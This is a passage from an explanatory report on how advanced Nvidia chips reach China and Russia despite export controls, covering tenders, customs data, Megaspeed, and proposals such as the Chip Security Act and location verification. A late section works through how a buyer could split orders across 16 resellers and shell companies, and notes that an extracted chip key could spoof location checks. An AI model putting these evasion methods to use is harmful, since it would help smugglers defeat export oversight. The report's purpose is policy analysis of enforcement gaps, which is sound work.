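Judging by the prices, most of these chips were probably older or cheaper models than the H100. The contracts ranged from about $10,000 to $259,000, and Reuters describes each purchase as no more than several servers and several dozen chips. Even the largest contract was worth slightly less than one server in the Thai order.

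Supermicro's reply fits this reading. It said the tenders described older or general-purpose servers that had been available in China before the controls, and that the winning suppliers were "not known Supermicro customers". Nvidia also said the products had been widely available earlier, and called them a negligible fraction of worldwide sales. Dell said it had found no evidence of shipping products with the restricted chips to the named buyers, but would keep investigating. Gigabyte said it obeyed Taiwanese law and international regulations, and did not answer further questions.

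Supermicro's and Dell's statements could both be true even if every tender was accurate. A retailer that bought from another trader would not appear among Supermicro's customers. Dell's reply covers only servers that it shipped to the named buyers with the chips already installed, and someone could have added the chips later. The institutes could have settled the matter by providing the serial numbers, but none of them answered Reuters.

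Daniel Gerkin, a lawyer at Kirkland & Ellis, told Reuters that chips could reach China without the manufacturer's knowledge. He said the US government would presumably find it hard to take action against a manufacturer that had checked its buyers properly. A thorough customer file can therefore protect the manufacturer even if it doesn't help anyone find the server. None of these servers appears to have been traced back to its first sale in any public case.

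Old stock is a less likely explanation for later tenders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates smuggling through public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip, roughly the price of a data-centre chip. These purchases came at least 20 months after the November 2023 rules. Some chips could still have been old or second-hand, but a retailer has little reason to keep such expensive stock for so long.

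The 56 chips would fill only seven eight-GPU servers. The true number is almost certainly higher, because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and buyers had bundled them into contracts worth millions of dollars. Private companies don't have to publish tenders. Some state buyers conceal their names, and The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* says this generally indicates a sensitive, state-controlled organisation. Tenders therefore reveal the least about the military buyers that most worry the United States.

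### Dell servers shipped from India to Russia

Customs data showed a much larger trade in 2024. Bloomberg's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024) used records from the trade-data firms ImportGenius and NBD to show that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company, sent 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August 2024. According to Militarnyi's *Indian Pharmaceutical Company Linked to $300M Electronics Shipment to Russia*, the specifications of 998 of them listed Nvidia H100 chips. At eight GPUs per server, that is almost 8,000 H100s.

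The shipments were worth $300 million, or about $270,000 per server. The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia* reports that the servers went to two Russian trading companies. The customs data therefore included the importers' names but probably not those of the organisations that would use the servers.

Shreya, which operates in Mumbai, began in Moscow in 1995 as a distributor of medicines and started shipping technology in September 2022, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Indian pharma company channels sanctioned AI servers used by military to Russia* (2024). Its first partners in that trade included companies that the United States later sanctioned.

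A drug company might well want two eight-GPU servers for research, but 1,111 would need about 11 megawatts before cooling. If Dell or one of its resellers had Shreya on file as the end user of that many servers, it had good reason to ask where they would run. It is unclear who sold the servers to Shreya. If several resellers did, and each named a different customer to Dell, Dell's files might not have contained Shreya's name.

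Customs data shows each exporter's total shipments, which separate resellers' files do not. Dell could have compared the shipments with its own Indian sales of the same model, since the 1,111 units were probably a large share of those sales. It could then have asked its resellers which end users still had their servers. Dell's Indian terms also forbid resellers to sell outside the country without approval, so Dell could have acted against a reseller without first proving a breach of export law.

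India does not apply American sanctions to its own companies. Nover wrote in *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* that it was unclear what the United States could do unless Dell or Nvidia had knowingly sold to the middleman. On 30 October 2024, three days after Bloomberg's report, the US government imposed sanctions on Shreya. Any routine screening would now stop an order in Shreya's name, but the servers were already in Russia. Shreya did not respond when invited to comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions*.

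Customs data can also reveal small shipments. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-GPU server. But customs data reveals such shipments only when the shipper describes the goods correctly, and Hao Global did not.

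### Who owned and ran Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that police there are investigating, is harder to assess because no one has shown that it gave sellers a false name. From 2023 to November 2025 it imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online. More than half were from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. A seller could look Megaspeed up and find a real company, but the company register left doubts about who owned and ran it.

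Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, part of a Chinese gaming group. It took the name Megaspeed in March 2023, when its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang (also known as Huang Le). That November, a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. Straits Times journalist Annabelle Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that the register lists one director for both companies, a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong.

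On paper, Megaspeed passed from a Chinese group to a Singaporean owner in eight months. Sellers generally needed no licence to supply Megaspeed in Singapore or Malaysia if Tan is the real owner, but they may have needed one for every controlled server if he holds the shares for someone in China. C4ADS describes a web of ultimate owners that may have ties to China, but this falls well short of proving that a Chinese company controls Megaspeed.

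Megaspeed's list of directors was a poor guide to who managed the company. Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, but American and Singaporean officials interviewed her as chief executive during a visit in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Megaspeed later said she left that August. The register may have been correct, since a chief executive need not be a director, but a seller who checked only the register would have missed the person who seems to have been in charge.

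A well-timed visit to an address can help. The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 and found an interior design firm. But Swiftdata had moved its registration there only in April, long after Megaspeed had received most of its chips, so we can infer little from the visit about what a seller would have found in 2024.

Aaron Bartnick, a technology-security official in the Biden administration, told The New York Times for *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* that Megaspeed raised "many red flags", including its ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned organisations. He thought Nvidia's executives should have questioned whether to let Megaspeed have the chips.

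Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026 after admitting to several affairs, including one with Alice Huang, and the board brought him back less than two weeks later, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It is unclear whether the relationship affected Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed, but it gives outsiders a reason to want those checks reviewed by someone independent.

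### Where Megaspeed's chips went, and who used them

American officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. At the H100 server's rate of 10 kilowatts for eight GPUs, the 136,000 chips in Megaspeed's customs records would need about 170 megawatts before cooling, and Blackwell chips generally draw more.

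The missing capacity could mean that chips had gone to China, or that Megaspeed had undisclosed sites or was waiting for space. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator who asked the Commerce Department to investigate, wrote that US officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre, so at least those chips had not yet been sent elsewhere.

Reuters later obtained Megaspeed's internal records. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), they show about $13.3 billion of AI computing deals in 2024 and 2025, a total that combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions. The total may therefore include some money more than once and is not directly comparable with the $4.6 billion of imports.

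The records often mention Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apex paid or agreed to pay $3.6 billion in deposits. Apex also had agreements for Blackwell systems and for computing capacity through 2028. Alibaba could have used that capacity over a network while the chips stayed in Malaysia. The deposits could also have paid for machines that Alibaba meant to take over, which would raise different legal questions.

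A sales record naming Megaspeed and a delivery address in Malaysia is consistent with every situation in this table. The table simplifies the rules and leaves out military uses.

| What happens to the servers | Before 19 November 2026 | For shipments since then | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sends them on to China without a licence | Unlawful | Unlawful | Customs entries, or inspections of the declared site |
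| They stay in Malaysia, but the buyer's ultimate parent is in China | Unlawful without a licence | Unlawful without a licence | Registers and financing agreements that reveal who controls the buyer |
| They stay in Malaysia, and a Chinese company rents them remotely | Generally lawful | Malaysia needs a licence, and large-scale rental to Chinese companies is itself a reason to require one | Rental contracts, payments and network records |
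| They stay in Malaysia, and a company with no Chinese parent uses them | Lawful without a licence | Lawful with a licence | A site visit and the user's own records |

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* that Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will contest its blacklisting. When Reuters reported on the internal records, Nvidia replied that its "policy is to comply". Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records. By then Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

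BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not find that any had occurred. The listing will make it hard for Megaspeed to get new chips or American spare parts, but it doesn't show where the existing chips are.

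The Justice Department leads the criminal investigation, which has not produced public charges. Megaspeed said in November that it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs. If the firm reads serial numbers from running machines and compares them with suppliers' records, the inventory could settle much of the question about diversion, but it would not show who had been using the machines.

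### American companies with Chinese owners

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) covers RiCloud AI, which runs data centres, and Aivres, which builds servers. The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026). Unlike Janford, the alleged front company in Florida, both openly work in the AI business.

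RiCloud is based in San Jose, and Nvidia's public filings correctly record its purchases as sales to a US company. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner by December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation, and later a "preferred" partner with priority access to advanced chips. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips*, reports that Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about its background checks.

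In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a whisky importer in Taiwan, for $120 million, almost 200 times Agencia's 2025 profit of $609,000. Li Qiang, the chairman of RiCloud's parent, had also become chairman of Agencia. Unlike RiCloud, a server maker with only RiCloud's order on file would not have known this. Agencia did not respond to CBS, but in February it had described data centres as part of a review of opportunities outside whisky.

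None of this makes the lease unlawful. If the servers stay in California and Agencia uses them remotely, nobody has exported them. If they go to Taiwan, the licence requirement depends partly on who receives them. Shipping them to a Taiwanese company without a Chinese parent may not require a licence, but shipping them to a RiCloud branch would, because its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The lease costs $400,000 per server, not far below what buying one might cost, so Agencia could control the servers for much of their useful life without appearing in a sales record.

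Aivres used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. It changed its name after the United States blacklisted Inspur companies in China in March 2023, though Aivres itself is not on the list. A seller searching for the name "Inspur" could therefore miss it, but asking about ownership would reveal the connection. ASUS's certificate covers ownership by listed parties, but xByte's form does not.

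Nvidia lists Aivres as an "elite" partner, its highest level. A New York Times analysis of trade records, cited by ChinaTechNews.com, found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The servers went to Megaspeed and Aolani, cloud companies that serve Alibaba and ByteDance. Much of this trade may have been for lawful remote use, because Chinese customers can rent such machines without taking delivery.

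### Joining these records to sellers' files

A regulator could combine these sources to check Aivres's shipments to Megaspeed, for example. Aivres should know how many servers it shipped, when and to where. Malaysian import entries would show how many arrived. A shortfall would suggest that some had gone elsewhere on the way, though late shipments and inconsistent descriptions could also cause one. Malaysian export entries might show servers leaving again. If the import and export entries didn't explain a difference between deliveries and a data centre's capacity, investigators would know which site to visit first.

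Names are unreliable for matching these records because companies change them. BIS listed "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed, but a seller's file might contain only the newer name. A company usually keeps its registration number when it changes its name, so matching is easier if the seller recorded that number. Serial numbers work better still for identifying a particular machine. If a tender or customs entry gives only "Dell server, eight H100s", an investigator cannot tell which of thousands of similar machines someone bought.

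An accurate order that matches an accurate import entry shows that the server arrived, but not who logs in to it. An engineer in Hangzhou can use a GPU in Malaysia without changing its owner, address or customs record. To identify the user, investigators would need the cloud company's contracts and network logs, and even those might name only an intermediary that rents the capacity to someone else.

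Public records also reveal much more about large companies than small ones. RiCloud's parent is listed in Hong Kong and Agencia on the Nasdaq, so both must disclose major deals. A privately owned firm in San Jose that bought two servers and rented them to a friend's company abroad would have no such duty. If the servers stayed in California, there would be no customs entry either, and the seller's invoice might be the only record of them outside the two companies.

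## Proposals to make sellers report or verify where machines are

If a seller's invoice is the only record of a server, a regulator has to know which seller to ask before it can find the machine. Several proposals would have someone report or check where machines are after the sale. As of December 2026, the Chip Security Act, a US bill on exported advanced chips, is the closest to becoming law. Nvidia has its own location software, and researchers have suggested registers of chip owners.

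### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) described a plan to add it and two other chip measures to the Senate's annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to the plan on 3 December. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

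Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it still has to pass this one, and the president has to sign it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who expects President Trump to sign almost anything in the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing.

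In June, the Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga (2026) offered the House a detailed proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, though the final wording may differ. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips, and machines containing them, that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism could be an electronic location check, a periodic audit at the end user's site, a periodic statement from an American company that it still controls all the machines, or another method that Commerce finds reliable. It need not be part of the chip.

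The mechanism has to show whether a machine has gone illegally to China or another "destination of concern", but not whether it is at its declared address. A server that moved from Penang to Jakarta could therefore pass.

Huizenga's text would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a central register of every covered product, with its location and current end user. Export control now has no such register. Commerce could require designers, makers, distributors and sellers to supply the information.

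The bill's June text also leaves Commerce to decide whether companies must report suspected diversion. In March, FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the bill, described a version that directed Commerce to make companies report credible information about possible diversion. Under the June text, Commerce's rule "may" require a report when a check cannot rule out that a machine has gone to a destination of concern. Without a reporting requirement, a seller could refuse an order like the Thai one without reporting its suspicions.

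The June text has no minimum quantity, so it covers even a single exported server. But it does not direct Commerce to apply the rules to machines in the United States, so it would not have covered HPE's supercomputers when Bitworks allegedly sold them to Janford in Florida. It also excludes chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. If RTX PRO 6000 cards count as workstation products, the text would not cover a workstation with four of them, even though export law controls those cards.

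### Checking a location by the speed of light

An electronic check is attractive because a dummy server with no working chip can't answer it. The research paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several methods and judges those based on delay the most promising. In these, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Researcher Erich Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically when they respond.

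Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip after five milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres, because light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. A round trip to Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, and a smuggler cannot shorten it because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A slow reply proves little, since a smuggler or a busy network could have delayed it.

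Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Johor. The method can also fail if someone extracts a chip's secret key and uses it to make a computer in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in China. This would take considerable skill, but a buyer with thousands of diverted chips could afford to try.

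### What Nvidia's software records

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects this kind of record. The owner installs a small program on each server, which sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. TechSpot reports that the service shows the physical location of the GPUs, from a world map down to individual machines. The service uses communication delays as one way to check whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

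Nvidia called the service optional in December 2025. It later made the service compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States but, according to Voltgrid News, gave no start date or list of covered models and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia says customers can use the software to verify their machines for BIS audits, but it does not say whether BIS would receive data at other times. Nvidia supports the software's signed identity reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, while most diversion cases so far have involved older chips, such as the H100.

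Nvidia's *User Interface Guide* says the service displays only machines whose GPUs the owner has enrolled. If a neocloud bought 100 servers and enrolled 90, the service would show only those 90. To detect the other ten, Nvidia would have to compare the enrolled machines with sales records from every maker and reseller that supplied the company, ideally by serial number.

### Licences, tips and registers

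A seller that applies for a licence to export chips to China creates a different record. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that in January 2026 BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips such as the H200. Under the new rules, the seller must certify that the recipient will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. BIS receives the buyer's name before shipment, however small the order. But smugglers do not apply for licences, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, so these checks currently add few new names to BIS's files.

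Another bill would pay people to report illegal exports to BIS. The Senate passed it unanimously in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. The bill would create no record of sales, but anonymous tips started both the Singapore investigation and, according to CRN, BIS's inquiry into the Thai orders. A reseller's employee could report an order for two servers as easily as one for 200.

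Researchers have also proposed registers that would track chips from owner to owner. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), recommend a chip registry and inspections of randomly chosen end users. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes tracking chip owners to enforce limits on AI training. Inspectors can check training runs at known data centres, but they also have to be sure that nobody has secretly gathered many chips.

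A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require governments to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a monitored site. Two eight-GPU H100 servers together are exactly at this limit, while a single server with eight B200s exceeds it because its combined TPP equals that of about 18 H100s. No government is known to have adopted the draft.

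| Proposal | Record | Holder | Who could read it | Purchases covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June text | Results of audits or location checks; optionally, each machine's place and end user | The companies that run the checks; Commerce, if it creates the register | Commerce | Any number of data-centre chips abroad |
| Fleet Intelligence | Identity, location and activity of enrolled GPUs | Nvidia's cloud service | The owner, presumably Nvidia, and BIS in an audit | Any number, but compulsory only for neoclouds outside the US |
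| Licensed sales to China | Application naming the parties, with promises about screening | The exporter and BIS | BIS and other agencies that review licences | Any number of licensed chips |
| Researchers' registers | Owner of each chip and later transfers | A government or international inspector | The inspector | Depends on the design |
| Draft treaty | Chip clusters and their sites | Member governments and a treaty body | Treaty inspectors | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s |

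### Cost, secrecy and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. The claim of infeasibility has become harder to defend since Nvidia began requiring its own customers to use location software.

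The electronic part may be fairly cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only need to update its chips' firmware, and that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that the update would not be much work. There seems to be no public estimate of the full cost, including staff to investigate failed checks. Huizenga's text would have Commerce analyse the costs and report to Congress within 210 days.

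The cost of inspections depends on the number of sites. If a visit costs $5,000, checking 128 servers in one hall costs about $39 per server, while checking two servers in a laboratory costs $2,500 per server, or about 1 per cent of each server's price. A regulator with a fixed budget would therefore have good reason to visit large sites first, even if smugglers had switched to small ones.

Nvidia's main objection in 2025 was about security. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that supports the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids such features. The June text says only that the law does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or anything that meaningfully undermines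 the chip's cybersecurity. It doesn't clearly stop Commerce from requiring one under other powers.

Even without a kill switch, a location check needs a connection to an outside server, which machines on isolated networks lack. CAIS Action Fund points out that chips already transmit data about temperature and power use, but often only the owner's administrators receive it. On-site audits would not need a connection, if Commerce accepted them, but they would cost more for small sites.

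Supporters can answer privacy objections well when the check is only a timed signal. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that a chip can confirm its location without sending any other data. But Fleet Intelligence also collects how busy each GPU is and how much power it uses. Anyone with these readings might work out when a company was training a model and roughly how large the run was. Commerce's optional register would also hold the names of end users. Huizenga leaves Commerce to work out how its rules would apply in countries with strict data laws.

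Resellers would find a customer register at BIS easier to accept than one at Dell or Nvidia, because a reseller that had to report every customer to its supplier could lose business to that supplier.

Sellers also worry about delay, and Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, the reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the November licence rule risked "vilifying an entire region". CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks could let BIS allow more exports to places like Malaysia. Without them, it says, BIS must either restrict exports broadly or approve more sales and accept more diversion. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would be asked to recommend where it could relax controls for chips that have a mechanism, but would not have to relax any.

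Some customers might buy Chinese chips to avoid being tracked, but they would give up a lot of performance. FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, after showing Congress that its other export powers had not solved the problem.

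### An order for 1,024 GPUs from 16 resellers

Suppose a buyer wants 1,024 H100s, or 128 eight-GPU servers. At $270,000 per server, they would cost about $34.6 million. A single order that large would probably attract the server maker's attention, and perhaps Nvidia's. The buyer instead orders eight servers from each of 16 resellers.

Each reseller sees a $2.16 million order for 64 GPUs from a company that says it wants to develop medical software. The servers need about 80 kilowatts, which many data centres can supply. If the payment arrives and the company isn't on a government list, the reseller has little reason to hold the order. All 128 servers together need 1.3 megawatts, far below the 10 megawatts at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny.

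Now suppose a law requires resellers to report any order of 16 servers or more. None of them reports anything, because every order is half that size. With a lower threshold, the buyer would need more resellers but could still avoid being reported. If resellers had to report orders of eight or more, the buyer could order at most seven from each, so it would need 19 resellers. At a threshold of four it would need 43, and at two it would need 128, one for every server. Finding that many willing sellers would be slow, and some might talk to each other or to the same distributor.

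A central register works better, but only if resellers report every order. If they reported only orders above 16 servers, the register would contain none of these purchases. If they reported every order, a computer could add up each buyer's orders and flag anyone who reached 16 servers. A buyer who used one name would reach that total with the second order, and the register would eventually show all 128 servers. The resellers would not need to see one another's customers.

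The volume of data would be manageable. If Nvidia sells about 750,000 data-centre GPUs a quarter, a rough estimate based on its revenue, that is equivalent to 375,000 eight-GPU servers a year. A bank processes far more transactions than that in a day. The main expense would be paying people to examine the flagged buyers.

The buyer can avoid the flag by using 16 companies, one for each reseller. If each company costs $5,000 to set up, the total is $80,000, about 0.2 per cent of the price of the servers. The register then shows 16 small customers with eight servers each, and an investigator has to look for details they share.

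If all 16 companies have their servers delivered to the same warehouse, the link between them is easy to see. A shared data centre is much weaker evidence, because hundreds of unrelated customers may rent space there. A shared registered office is also weak evidence, because one company-services firm can provide an address for thousands of clients.

If the $34.6 million comes from one account that pays several resellers directly, a register that includes the payer's name will reveal this. A more careful buyer would first move the money into 16 separate accounts. The resellers would then see 16 different payers, and only the banks could trace the money one step further back.

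People reuse telephone numbers, email addresses and delivery instructions, often because managing 16 separate identities is tedious. A register would capture this reuse only if resellers reported the buyer's contact details as well as the buyer's name.

Serial numbers can link the companies only after the sale, since each server has a different number. If a technician finds a server sold to one company in the same rack as a server sold to another, the two numbers lead back to both orders. This works only if each reseller chose to record which numbers went to which customer.

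Matching on a single detail would also produce many false alarms. Suppose the register contains 20,000 small buyers, which makes about 200 million possible pairs. If a detail matches by chance in one pair out of 100,000, there will be about 2,000 innocent matches, compared with only 120 pairs among the 16 companies. Requiring two independent details to match would cut the expected number of innocent matches to 0.02. The true number would be higher because real details are rarely independent. Firms in the same building, for example, may share an accountant as well as an address. But a buyer whose companies shared only one detail would escape the stricter test.

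| What the authorities have | Buyer uses one name | Buyer uses 16 names |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of orders for 16 or more servers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Register of all orders, added up by buyer | A flag at the second order | 16 buyers with eight servers each, and no flag |
| The same register, with addresses, payers and contacts | A flag at the second order | A possible match, if the buyer reused details |
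| Location checks, if the servers are in Malaysia | 128 servers outside China | 128 servers outside China |

If inspectors also visited a random 5 per cent of small buyers each year, they would have about a 56 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the 16 companies. They would probably find eight working servers at the declared address, though, so the visit would help only if they also asked who paid for the servers and who logged in to them.

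If the buyer kept all the servers in the United States, neither the Chip Security Act's location checks nor Nvidia's software requirement would apply. The draft treaty would catch this arrangement if the authorities knew where the servers were, because it would treat each group of 64 H100s as a cluster four times its limit. The buyer could respond by putting one server at each of 128 addresses. The draft also counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, but an inspector would first have to discover the connection.

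### Training one model at 16 sites

Such a scattered purchase matters more if the servers can train a model together. In ordinary training, GPUs exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues described a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In their experiment, eight groups of machines matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

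Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, used a related method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It trained the model on a trillion tokens, or pieces of text, using up to 14 eight-GPU servers at a time on three continents. To its seller, each server could have been an ordinary order for one machine.

Sites need not exchange much data. Changes to a model with 10 billion parameters take up about 10 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can send this in 80 seconds, which is a small delay if the sites exchange results every half hour.

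A low reporting threshold that pushed the buyer towards putting a single server at each site would limit the size of the model, unless the buyer used a more complicated method that divides the model between sites. In the simple method, every site must hold a complete copy of the model and its training data structures, which take up roughly 16 bytes per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion parameters. A site with eight servers has room for about eight times as many.

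If each of the 1,024 GPUs achieves 40 per cent of its advertised 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, together they perform about 3.5 × 10²² operations a day. They would reach 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft treaty allows for any training run, in 29 days, or about 36 days if slow connections wasted a fifth of the time. They would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁵ operations, above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and almost eight years to reach 10²⁶. The largest training runs therefore need far more GPUs than 16 small orders would supply, but a treaty with a low limit would have to cover buyers of this size.

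A sales register doesn't show whether 16 companies are training one model together or doing unrelated work. Network operators might notice large transfers between the same addresses at regular intervals. If the owners had enrolled their GPUs in Fleet Intelligence, its readings could show GPUs at all the sites pausing together, but these readings raise the strongest privacy objections. Investigators who found one site could follow its traffic to the other 15, and would then need the resellers' files to learn who had bought the servers.
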